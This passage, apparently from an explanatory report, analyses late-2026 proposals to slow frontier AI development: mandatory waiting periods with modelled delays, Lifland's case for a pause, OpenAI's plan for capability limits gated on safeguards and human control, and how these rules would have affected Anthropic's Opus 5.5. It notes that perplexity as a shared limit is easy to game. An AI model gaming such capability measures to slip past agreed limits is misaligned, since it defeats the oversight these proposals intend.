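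Waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's model. The table gives its median estimates of how long they would delay two milestones if companies followed them the whole time AI was speeding up its own development.

| Wait before a new model can help with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
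| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect than the one-time training delay because it repeats with every new model. The estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic has so far promised only to try the 14-day version.

Lifland would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious about a deal. They disagree largely about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, American companies could slow down and perhaps stay ahead. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown would need China's agreement.

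### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also published a proposal on 30 November. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

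Such an agreement would avoid Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because every company would stop at the same point, but it would need a measure they all accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan of Anthropic replied that it is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

### Opus 5.5 under the November rules

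If these rules had come into force in September, the training delay would not have affected Opus 5.5, because the model was already far enough along for METR to test. If the delay had instead applied before the model's pretraining and pushed every later step back by six weeks, Opus 5.5 would have come out on 3 November, six days before Fable 5.2 overtook it.

Of Anthropic's three steps, only the release pause could have stopped the launch. Opus 5.5 was the company's most capable public model, and its cyber classifiers still needed their temporary wider safety margin, so a rule against releasing any new frontier model until the filters improve would have delayed it. But Amodei's stated concern in November was that the classifiers weren't good enough for "more capable models". Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so a rule based on absolute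 ability would probably have allowed the weaker Opus 5.5.

The 14-day wait would have restricted Anthropic's researchers but not its customers. If training was complete when METR got the model, the wait would have ended by 22 September, the day of the launch. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have ended between 7 November and 7 December, covering nearly all of Opus 5.5's time as Anthropic's best public model.

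The effect of OpenAI's proposal would have depended on where companies set the limit. Going by the pretraining losses Kaplan published, a limit between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would have required Anthropic to demonstrate its safeguards first. A limit at a loss of 0.240 would have applied to Anthropic's unreleased August model but not to the more capable Opus 5.5.
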